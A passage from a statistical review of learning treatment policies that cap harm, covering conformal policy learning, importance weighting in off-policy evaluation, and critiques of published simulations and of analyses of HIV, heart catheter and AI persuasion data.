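For graded outcomes, Scauda and colleagues limit the worst-case harm value. The harm value is the expected size of the loss, and it is largest when the people who do best under the reference action do worst under the treatment, and so on down the ranking. In the earlier example with normal outcomes, the worst-case harm value is 0.31, which is the harm value at a correlation of −1. The worst-case harm rate, however, is twice the harm rate at that correlation.

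Scauda and colleagues use real data from I-SPY2, a trial of breast cancer drugs given before surgery. The data cover 987 patients in ten arms, including a shared control arm, and the outcome is whether all invasive cancer had disappeared by the time of surgery. They conclude that considering harm may change which combinations of drug and patient group should have lower priority in further trials.

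Among patients with HER2-positive tumours, 3 of the 19 with hormone receptors responded in the control arm and 18 of 35 in the best arm. Of those without hormone receptors, 5 of 12 responded in the control arm and 12 of 15 in the best arm. The average effect is larger in the patients without hormone receptors, 0.38 against 0.36. But the worst-case score is higher in those with them, 2.3 against 1.9, because so few of these patients responded in the control arm that a switch can harm at most 16% of the group. The samples are so small that one more response among the 19 control patients would lower their group's score to 1.4 and reverse the order. The trial also changed its assignment probabilities as results came in, so a proper analysis has to adjust for that instead of relying on the raw rates.

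### Testing each person for harm

All the rules so far depend on models of the success rates. If a model estimates μ1 at 0.95 when it is really 0.85, the estimated worst-case harm rate can be a third of the true one, and the policy can exceed the limit. Jin and Egami's conformal policy learning avoids this problem in randomised trials. It is named after conformal inference, a family of methods that assess a new case by ranking it among earlier ones.

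The method treats each decision as a statistical test. The hypothesis is that treatment would harm the new person, which for a binary outcome means Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1. The policy treats the person only if the p-value is at most λ, which is strong enough evidence against the hypothesis. For the policy to keep its limit, the p-value has to satisfy

Pr(the person would be harmed and p ≤ λ) ≤ λ.

The hypothesis here is true for some people and false for others, whereas in an ordinary test it is fixed. The guarantee bounds the probability that a person is both vulnerable and treated, which is the policy's harm rate.

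In a trial that assigned people to treatment or control by a fair coin toss, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the records into a training set and a calibration set. Use the training set to model the success rates and give each kind of person a priority score, such as the estimated average effect divided by the estimated worst-case harm rate.
2. Mark everyone in the calibration set who was possibly harmed. These are the treated people who failed, who might have succeeded without treatment, and the untreated people who succeeded, who might have failed with it. Jin and Egami call this mark a proxy label, because it stands in for the harm that nobody can observe.
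3. For each kind of person, keep only the calibration records from one arm of the trial, the one in which the training models predict fewer proxy labels of possible harm.
4. Count the possibly harmed people whose priority score is at least as high as the new person's, and compute p = (1 + this count) / (1 + the number of calibration records kept).
5. Treat the new person if p ≤ λ and their estimated average effect is positive.

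Suppose the calibration set has 199 records and λ is 0.05. If seven possibly harmed people rank at least as high as the newcomer, p is 8/200 = 0.04, which is below λ, so the newcomer gets the treatment. With 12 such people, p rises to 13/200 = 0.065 and the newcomer is not treated. The p-value is roughly the harm rate of a policy that treats everyone who ranks at least as high as the newcomer, if everyone possibly harmed is counted as harmed.

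With too few calibration records, the test never recommends treatment, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration records. A limit of 0.025 therefore requires at least 39 records.

### Why the limit holds in a finite sample

The proof relies on exchangeability. The newcomer comes from the same population as the people in the calibration set, so each of these 200 people is equally likely to be the newcomer.

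An observer who knew which of the 200 people would be harmed by treatment could rank those people by priority score. A newcomer who would be harmed is treated only if p is at most 0.05, which means that at most nine possibly harmed people rank at least as high. Everyone in the calibration set who would be harmed carries the proxy label, whichever arm they were in, so at most nine of them can rank at least as high as the newcomer. The newcomer must therefore be in the top ten of the observer's ranking. At most ten of the 200 people can be in that top ten, so the chance that the newcomer is one of them is at most 10/200 = 0.05.

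The limit holds even if the models are wrong. Bad models rank people poorly, so the policy treats fewer people or the wrong ones. However, the models must be fitted on records outside the calibration set, because otherwise the calibration records would no longer be comparable with a new person's.

### Why the method keeps only one arm

The proxy label overstates harm, because most people who fail with treatment would also have failed without it. In the example with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, 30% of treated people and 50% of untreated people have the label. A calibration set with both arms would give a possible harm rate of 40%. Keeping only the treated people lowers this to 30%, which is the worst-case harm rate. For people with success rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the untreated arm is the better choice because it gives a rate of 10%, compared with 60% for the treated arm.

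Jin and Egami call this selective calibration. If the training models pick the wrong arm, the count is too high but still valid. In a balanced trial, each kind of person has the same chance of being in the chosen arm, so the selection doesn't change the mix of people in the calibration set. If the trial used unequal but known probabilities, the analyst can keep the finite-sample guarantee by weighting each record by one over its probability of entering the calibration set.

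No method can avoid the loss of benefit that comes from assuming the worst. Jin and Egami prove that, if the models become accurate as records accumulate and ties in the priority score are negligible, the policy's outcome approaches the best that any policy can achieve while keeping the worst-case harm rate within λ. The pessimistic rule aims for the same outcome. Conformal policy learning adds protection against bad models, but it still treats only a sixth of people in the first table of this section.

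### When the treatment probabilities are unknown

In an archive, nobody knows how likely each patient was to receive treatment, so the analyst has to estimate the weights. Jin and Egami start with weights based on estimated treatment probabilities. They then look for the most even weights that make the calibration set match all the records on both the average initial weight and the average worst-case harm that the models estimate among people the policy would treat.

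The guarantee is now doubly robust, meaning that it holds if either the harm model or the model of treatment probabilities is right. If the harm model is right, matching the average harm ensures that the calibration set contains the right amount of harm, even if the weights are wrong. If the treatment probabilities are right, the procedure recovers the correct weights. In both cases, the harm rate is at most λ in the limit as the number of records, N, grows, though it may exceed λ in any finite archive. If the errors in both models shrink in proportion to N^(−1/4), the excess harm shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

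The guarantee still assumes no unmeasured confounding. Without that, the policy can exceed its limit even if both models fit the data perfectly.

### How well the limit held in simulations

Jin and Egami tested conformal policy learning on simulated trials with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 records and a harm limit of 0.10. They compared it with a policy that maximises the average outcome, the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues, and a simple rule that treats the estimated worst-case harm rates as correct. Over 200 runs in each of four settings, all three alternatives far exceeded the limit. Conformal policy learning kept harm at or just below 10%, even when the analyst could not see some features that determined the outcomes. Its success rate was also close to the best possible under the limit.

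The comparison was hard for the other methods because Jin and Egami paired the potential outcomes in the most harmful way, which violates the assumption of a non-negative correlation. The pairing does not affect the records, so every method would have learned the same policies if the outcomes had been independent. Conformal policy learning would then have harmed fewer than 10% of people, and the other methods would have looked better.

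Another simulation limited the harm rate to 0.01 and compared two priority scores. Half the population had large average effects and a high worst-case harm rate, and the other half had small values of both. Ranking people by average effect per unit of harm led to treating mostly the first half, and ranking them by worst-case harm alone led to treating mostly the second. Ranking by harm alone is meant to treat as many people as possible, which is a questionable goal when they gain little.

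In simulated logged data with a limit of 0.05, the harm rate stayed within the limit when either the outcome models or the treatment model was right. When both were wrong, the harm rate could moderately exceed the limit, in settings that Jin and Egami designed to make the method fail.

### AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami also applied the method to a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief in it. Some then talked to a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue them out of it, and the others had a neutral conversation with the model. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

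For the analysis, success means a belief score below 50 after the conversation. A person is harmed if a neutral conversation would have left them below 50 but the persuasive one does not. Jin and Egami set the limit at 0.025, used 40% of participants for training and 40% for calibration, and tested the policies on the remaining 667. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated ceiling on the harm rate | Estimated success rate |
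|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 0.039 (0.011) | 0.274 (0.022) |
| Conformal, ranked by effect per unit of harm | 605 | 0.025 (0.009) | 0.254 (0.025) |
| Conformal, ranked by harm alone | 615 | 0.021 (0.009) | 0.250 (0.023) |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.001 (0.0002) | 0.104 (0.018) |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.100 (0.019) |

The data do not establish Jin and Egami's claim that treating everyone violates the limit. The 0.039 is an upper bound on the harm rate, and because the average effect is strongly positive, the overall success rates are also compatible with no harm. Even the upper bound is only about 1.3 standard errors above 0.025. The test data alone also cannot confirm that the conformal policies are within the limit, because the standard errors for those policies are about 0.009, so that assurance comes from the theorem.

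The first conformal policy treats all but 62 of the 667 people. Compared with treating everyone, its estimated success rate is 0.02 lower, a net loss of about 13 successes, and its ceiling on harm is lower by about 10 people. On these noisy estimates, it prevents at most 10 harms, so a decision-maker would have to weigh harm more heavily than benefit to prefer it.

The random policy in the table shows that meeting a harm limit doesn't make a policy useful. Treating people at random with probability λ harms at most a share λ of the population, however dangerous the treatment is, and requires no data. Treating nobody is even safer, but neither policy does much good, so an analyst should report the average outcome next to the harm rate.

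A more demanding benchmark would be to treat as many people at random as the limit allows. The harm ceiling for treating everyone is 0.039, so this means treating about 64% of participants, for an expected success rate of about 0.21. The conformal policy does better, at 0.254, so its choice of whom to treat seems to help, but much less than it appears to in the comparison with 16 treated people.

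### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over people and datasets, so it does not ensure that a policy learned from a particular dataset has a harm rate below the limit.

Suppose the calibration set has 199 records, the limit λ is 0.05, the ranking and the choice of arm are ideal, and the outcomes pair up in the worst way. The harm rate of the learned policy then follows a beta distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the average policy meets the limit but about 46% of calibration sets produce a policy that exceeds it. Testing at 0.03 instead of 0.05 would cut that share to about 6%, but the policy would treat fewer people. A hospital that learns one policy and uses it for years may prefer the stricter level.

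The guarantee also does not limit harm among particular kinds of people or among those treated. Jin and Egami suggest running the procedure separately within each subgroup that needs protection, using only that subgroup's calibration records. Small subgroups will then have few records, and the policy may treat nobody in them.

Newcomers must also come from the same population as the records. Additional weights can correct for a change in the mix of features if the analyst knows how the mix has changed, but they cannot correct for differences in how the treatment works in the new population.

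The method covers a binary outcome and a single choice between treatment and control. Splitting a graded outcome into success and failure hides some harm. In the conspiracy study, a participant whose belief score would have been 60 after a neutral conversation but rises to 95 after the persuasive one does not count as harmed. Sequences of decisions are a deeper problem because a new policy changes which states patients reach. Patients at their fifth visit under the new policy may differ from fifth-visit patients in the records, so the two groups are no longer exchangeable.

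## Checking the learned policy, and what the published tests show

Before anyone uses a learned policy, an analyst should estimate how it would perform. The estimate has to come from old records, in which doctors often did not do what the policy recommends.

### Reweighting the old records

The usual method is importance weighting. The analyst keeps only the records in which the logged action matches the policy's choice, and gives each of them the weight

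w = 1 / π_b(A | X),

where π_b(A | X) is the probability that the logging policy chose action A for someone with features X. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares this to drawing a sub-sample of patients whose treatment matched the recommendation. If doctors rarely treated a certain kind of patient, the few they did treat have to represent many others, so they get large weights.

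In an earlier example, doctors treat 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of the rest. Suppose the archive now records severity and the new policy treats everyone.

| Per 100 patients | Severely ill | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50 | 50 |
| Received treatment | 40 | 10 |
| Received treatment and survived | 20 | 9 |
| Weight of each treated patient | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |

The estimated survival rate under the new policy is the weighted number of survivors divided by the total weight:

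(20 × 1.25 + 9 × 5) / (40 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) = 70 / 100 = 70%.

Without weights, the estimate would be 29 out of 50, or 58%, because most of the treated patients were severely ill.

Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients makes this weighted importance sampling. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prefers this version because it is more stable. The estimate has some bias in small samples, but this disappears as records accumulate.

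The weights have to reflect how the doctors chose. If the analyst ignored severity and used the overall treatment rate of 50% for everyone, each treated patient would have a weight of 2, and the estimate would go back to 58%.

Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 312.5 = 32.

The 50 matching records therefore give about as much information as 32 equally weighted ones. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) warns that when this equivalent number is small, it is hard to tell how good a policy is.

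### Scoring harm with the model that trained the policy

Li and colleagues use the same weights to estimate harm. No record shows whether an action harmed the patient, so they replace the outcome in the formula with the estimated harm rate of the policy's action. They don't describe fitting a separate model for this, so the test appears to use the same harm estimates that the policy was trained to keep low.

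Suppose a treatment has an average effect of 0.2 and harms 30% of people in each of ten equal groups. With a penalty weight of 0.8, the penalty is 0.24, so the best policy treats nobody. If estimation errors put the harm rate at 20% in five groups and 40% in the other five, the learned policy will treat the first five. The harm rate among treated people, estimated with the same model used to select those groups, will then be 20% instead of the true 30%.

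A second harm model, fitted to different patients, would also make errors, but it would have no particular tendency to underestimate harm in the groups the policy had chosen, so its estimate would be closer to 30% on average. If both models used the same wrong assumption about the outcome correlation, the second would not correct it.

Importance weighting doesn't solve this problem either. An analyst with a harm model can calculate the harm rate of the policy's action for every recorded state and take an unweighted average, as Wu and colleagues do with the heart catheter data. Li and colleagues' formula estimates the same average from fewer records, but only if the one-step weights are correct.

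### Weights for a sequence of decisions

In a sequence of decisions, a new policy also changes which states patients reach. The standard correction multiplies a patient's weights from every step so far, so a patient counts only if their entire history matches the new policy. Li and colleagues use only the weight from the current step, which corrects for the action but leaves the mix of states as it was under the logging policy.

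Suppose doctors operate on 10% of patients at the first visit, and the new policy would operate on everyone. At the second visit, the policy's chosen drug harms 40% of the patients who have had the operation and none of the others. The harm rate at the second visit would be 40% under the new policy. One-step weights give an estimate of 4%, because only a tenth of the second-visit patients in the archive have had the operation.

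More records would not bring the estimate closer to 40%. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients*, point out that replacing cumulative weights with one-step weights ignores the change in states and leaves a bias that does not vanish. They were writing about methods for improving a policy, but the substitution is the same. Liu and Agarwal (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, say that earlier methods of that kind had generally ignored the mismatch in states.

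The shortcut is tempting because hardly any patients match a policy over many steps, and Li and colleagues' HIV data contain 60 monthly decisions. *DualDICE* (2019) calls this problem the "curse of horizon", since the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Reweighting logged data to evaluate a learned policy can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients. This is 0.21%, far below the 10% minimum in a common rule of thumb. The largest cumulative weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

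Some researchers soften the policy by giving it a small probability of choosing other actions, which lets more patient histories count. The result then applies to the softened policy, which may not be the one a hospital intends to use.

Another approach multiplies the one-step weight by a state ratio, which is how often a state would occur under the new policy divided by how often it occurs in the records. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) gives the formula. In the example, the ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10 for patients who have had the operation and zero for the others. The estimated harm rate becomes 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is correct.

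An analyst has to estimate these ratios from the same records, and the results can depend on technical choices. *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple method that was at least as accurate as leading alternatives in simulated control tasks, but found that the best settings could vary substantially with the discount factor. No method can estimate what happens in a state that nobody in the records reached.

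### Li and colleagues' simulations

In a simulation, the researcher knows both potential outcomes and can measure harm directly. Li and colleagues ran two simulations, repeating each 100 times. The main comparison followed 1,000 people for 20 steps. They compared their policy with one learned without a penalty, with the logging policy and with random actions.

In the linear simulation, the next state and the outcome are

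X_{t+1} = 0.8X_t − 0.2 + 0.3A_t + ω_t,

Y_t = 0.3 + 0.4X_t − 0.6A_tX_t + ν_t,

where A is 1 for treatment and 0 for the reference action. The noise terms ω and ν have distributions N(0, 0.1) and N(0, 0.05). The logging policy treats with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5X)), so it treats more often as X rises, although treatment then does more immediate damage.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
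|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Logging policy | 1.249 | 0.133 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

The smallest penalty seems worthwhile because it cuts average harm by 44% and lowers the outcome by less than 2%. Harm stops falling above β = 0.5, and the policy does worse than random actions at β = 0.7 and worse than the logging policy at β = 0.9.

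Readers of the main text could easily pick the wrong weight. Its charts for the linear simulation are labelled β = 0.5, but their values (an outcome of 2.264 and harm of 0.070) match the row for β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the outcome falls by 26% in the detailed results.

Both simulations set the outcome correlation ρ to 1, with equal noise under the two actions, so the penalty is always either zero or its full amount. In the linear simulation, treatment harms everybody whose state is above zero and nobody whose state is below it, so no group with a positive average effect contains a harmed minority. A policy without a penalty may still treat people above zero, because treatment raises the next state by 0.3 and higher positive states have better outcomes without treatment. The penalty discourages accepting a loss now for a gain later.

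The equations also imply that a better policy was available. Treating people only when their state is below zero harms nobody. The mean outcome is then 0.3 − 0.2X below zero and 0.3 + 0.4X above it, so it is never less than 0.3. Over 20 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, the total is at least 0.3 × 8.78 = 2.63, whatever the starting states.

Every total in the table is lower than that. Since this rule never incurs a penalty, the best penalised policy must have an outcome of at least 2.63, however large β is. If Li and colleagues used the published equations and settings, the drop to 0.981 is a failure of the learning algorithm, because avoiding harm does not require it. The brief training of the neural network, described earlier, might be one cause.

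The measure of harm is also unclear. The printed formula averages Y(0) − Y(1) over everyone for whom treatment would be worse, whether or not the policy treats them. A policy that treated nobody would still have a positive harm score, which could explain why harm stops falling at 0.043. The outcomes in the table cannot have come from exactly the printed outcome formula, because it divides the discounted total by the number of steps as well as by the number of people, which would give far smaller values.

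The nonlinear simulation uses curved functions for both the next state and the outcome, and its results are more encouraging:

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.780 | 0.096 |
| β = 0.60 | 3.741 | 0.067 |
| β = 0.70 | 3.572 | 0.048 |
| β = 0.80 | 3.425 | 0.038 |
| β = 0.90 | 3.380 | 0.035 |
| Logging policy | 2.783 | 0.099 |
| Random actions | 2.799 | 0.079 |

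A weight of 0.60 reduces harm by 30% and the outcome by 1%. Even at 0.90, the policy has a much better outcome than the logging policy and causes about a third as much harm. The charts' label of β = 1.0 is again doubtful, because their outcome of 3.393 lies between the results for 0.80 and 0.90.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of people from 100 to 2,000 and concluded that learning becomes more stable with more data. In the nonlinear simulation, however, the penalised policy's results barely changed. Its average outcome was 3.396 with 100 people and 3.393 with 2,000, and the standard deviation between repetitions fell only from 0.149 to 0.143. If a shortage of data had been limiting the policy, both figures should have improved noticeably. The remaining variation may come from randomness in training the neural network, which adding more people would not remove.

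### The HIV test

For their test on medical data, Li and colleagues used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 monthly records each. Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues generated the dataset from a European patient database and describe it in *The Health Gym* (2022). Their method trains one neural network to produce artificial records that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. They report that the synthetic data reproduce the variables' distributions, correlations and trends over time. That makes the data useful for trying out methods, but it doesn't guarantee that changing a synthetic patient's drugs has the same effect as it would on a real patient.

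Li and colleagues reduced the treatments to four actions by splitting the main drug combinations into two categories and the additional drugs, called NNRTIs, into two more. They calculated the outcome with a scoring function from earlier HIV research and used one of the four actions as the reference.

| Penalty weight β | Assumed ρ | Outcome | Harm rate | Reduction in harm | Loss of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
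| None | – | 6.063 | 0.268 | – | – |
| 3 | 0 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 54% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.317 | 0.126 | 53% | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 5.701 | 0.130 | 51% | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 70% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.085 | 0.109 | 59% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 5.246 | 0.113 | 58% | 13% |
| 7 | 0 | 5.095 | 0.065 | 76% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 4.901 | 0.065 | 76% | 19% |
| 7 | 1 | 5.066 | 0.077 | 71% | 16% |

The logging policy has an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383, and random actions have 3.360 and 0.339.

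Li and colleagues say that when the penalty weight β exceeds 3, the penalty cuts harm by about 70% while keeping the outcome comparable. The average reduction over the six settings with weights of 5 and 7 is 68%, but at a weight of 5 it ranges from 58% to 70%, depending on the assumed correlation. The outcome falls by 13% to 19% in these six settings, which seems too much to call comparable. They report no standard errors.

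The policy learned without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 at all three values of ρ. This policy ignores harm, so it should not change with ρ, but its estimated harm rate should, because ρ determines how much individual effects vary. The harm rates of the logging policy and of random actions are also the same at every value of ρ. Li and colleagues probably scored all three policies with a single value of ρ, which they do not report.

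If they used that same value to score the penalised policies, the comparisons in the table are fair but show only how ρ affects training, not how much harm any one policy would cause if the true correlation were different. If they scored each penalised policy with its own ρ, at most one of the three sets of results can be fairly compared with 0.268.

The weights are another reason to doubt the estimates. Li and colleagues say that they approximated the logging policy by the overall frequency of each action. If they used these frequencies in the weights, they made the same mistake as the analyst who ignored severity in the first example. Doctors choose HIV drugs partly according to the patient's condition, so a drug that they mostly give to healthier patients would look better than it is, and a policy could appear to improve outcomes by recommending it. This might account for part of the gap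 between 3.345 under the logging policy and 6.063 under the policy learned without a penalty.

The reference action may also be uncommon. Kuo and colleagues list each drug's share of the synthetic records. If the numeric codes follow the order of that list, the reference action requires one of two NNRTIs that together appear in about 9% of records. The alternative category combines a third NNRTI with taking no NNRTI, so a harm rate for that category would average over two quite different treatments.

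Li and colleagues do not report the outcome of giving every patient the reference action, which would cause no harm by definition. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much benefit the penalised policies provide in return for their remaining harm.

The HIV test shows that a penalty lowers harm as measured by the model that sets the penalty. It offers little evidence about harm to real patients, because the patients in the test are artificial, the harm estimates are not independent, and the weights ignore changes in the patients' states.

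### Wu and colleagues' simulations

Wu and colleagues' simulations have a more convincing measure of harm. They generated both potential outcomes for each person and counted the people whom the policy treated and for whom treatment was worse. With a harm limit of 0.05, as reported earlier, their rules cut the harm rate from about 0.15 to 0.05, while the success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.52. (Their remark that lower harm rates correspond to higher rewards is the wrong way round.)

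They describe the fall in the success rate as minor, but the comparison should start from what happens without treatment. The chance that a person succeeds under the reference action is

Φ((X₁ + X₂ + X₃)/3 + δU),

where the three recorded features X and the unrecorded variable U all have standard normal distributions, and δ sets the influence of U. By symmetry, the success rate is exactly 0.50 if nobody receives treatment. The treatment therefore adds about 0.06 under the policy that is best on average, and only about 0.02 under the harm limit. Two-thirds of the gain has gone.

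The harm limit spares 10% of the population a harm but lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points, so about 14% of the population must miss out on a benefit.

On these rounded figures, treating a third of people at random would do equally well, reducing the harm rate from 0.15 to 0.05 and the gain from 0.06 to 0.02. This is due more to the simulation than to the method. When U has no effect, the average gain per unit of harm lies between about 0.38 and 0.47 for 95% of people, so even a perfect rule would gain little from choosing carefully whom to treat.

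The simulation also made estimation easy, because Wu and colleagues fitted probit regressions to data whose true success rates had exactly that form. Real outcomes rarely follow the analyst's model so closely.

### The heart catheter data

Nobody knows the true harm rate in the heart catheter archive of 5,735 patients, so Wu and colleagues estimated it in three ways: assuming independent potential outcomes, assuming a correlation of at least 0.1, and taking the worst case. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to obtain confidence intervals.

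The policy that follows the average effect gives the catheter to 75% of patients. With a harm limit of 0.05, the pessimistic rule and the version that caps the worst case give it to between 38% and 40%, close to the 38% who received it from their doctors. The doctors' own decisions have an estimated harm rate between 0.055 and 0.079, depending on the assumption. These rates are averages over all patients, so the highest corresponds to about 21% of those who received a catheter.

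According to Wu and colleagues, the two cautious rules achieve significantly better survival than the doctors did, with less harm, while using the catheter about as often. The rule based on average effects has the highest estimated survival, but its advantage over the rule that assumes independence, or the one that assumes a correlation of at least 0.1, is not statistically significant. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.02, the pessimistic and capped rules gave the catheter to far fewer patients.

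These comparisons are biased towards the learned rules. Wu and colleagues estimate survival by adding up predictions from probit models of the same kind that chose the treatments, fitted to the same archive. A rule that gives each patient the option with the higher predicted survival will get the highest score from those predictions, even if they are wrong. The doctors' decisions also depended on information that the models do not contain, such as how a patient looked at the bedside. If that information affected survival, the score would not include the benefit of using it.

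The 75% is surprising too, because the original investigators found higher mortality among catheterised patients. If the catheter lowers average survival but helps 75% of patients according to their features, then the average loss among the other 25% must be more than three times the average gain among the 75%. That is possible, but a mistake in the models or an unrecorded difference between patients is at least as plausible. Wu and colleagues do not discuss the conflict. A hospital would need to find out which patients account for it before using such a rule.

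### A checklist for a new policy

1. **Estimate harm under several outcome correlations.** Keep the policy fixed and change only the value of ρ used to score it. Include the worst case, as Wu and colleagues do. Then train new policies under different values of ρ as a separate exercise, and score all of them under every value.

2. **Use a held-out harm model.** Set aside some patients before training begins, with all of their visits, and fit the scoring model to them alone. If its harm estimate is much higher than the training model's, the policy has probably taken advantage of estimation errors.

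3. **Check the overlap.** Report the effective sample size, the largest weight and the number of matching records for each action. It also helps to estimate the policy's value in two different ways. In the stroke study, two such estimates differed by 0.055, well above the researchers' limit of 0.02. The gap shrank to 0.007 once they had adjusted the outcome measure for confounding. Close agreement is reassuring, but both estimates can share the same bias.

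4. **Report results by subgroup.** Give the outcome, the harm rate and the number of matching records for each group, because a low overall harm rate can hide a high rate in a small one. In the synthetic HIV data, only 6.6% of records belong to women. If that share also holds for patients, there are about 590 women, and the records that match a new policy will come from fewer still.

5. **Compare the policy with what people already do.** The logging policy's outcome is the plain average of the recorded outcomes, so it needs no weights. Estimate the harm of the logged actions with the same held-out model and the same ρ as for the new policy. The comparison should also include the policy with no penalty, random actions and the reference action for everyone.

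6. **Look for signs of too heavy a penalty.** One is an outcome that keeps falling as β rises while harm stays the same, as in the linear simulation above β = 0.5. Others are a policy that does worse than the logging policy or random actions, and one that gives nearly everyone the reference action. If a simple rule has both a better outcome and less harm, the learning algorithm has failed, and changing β may not fix it.
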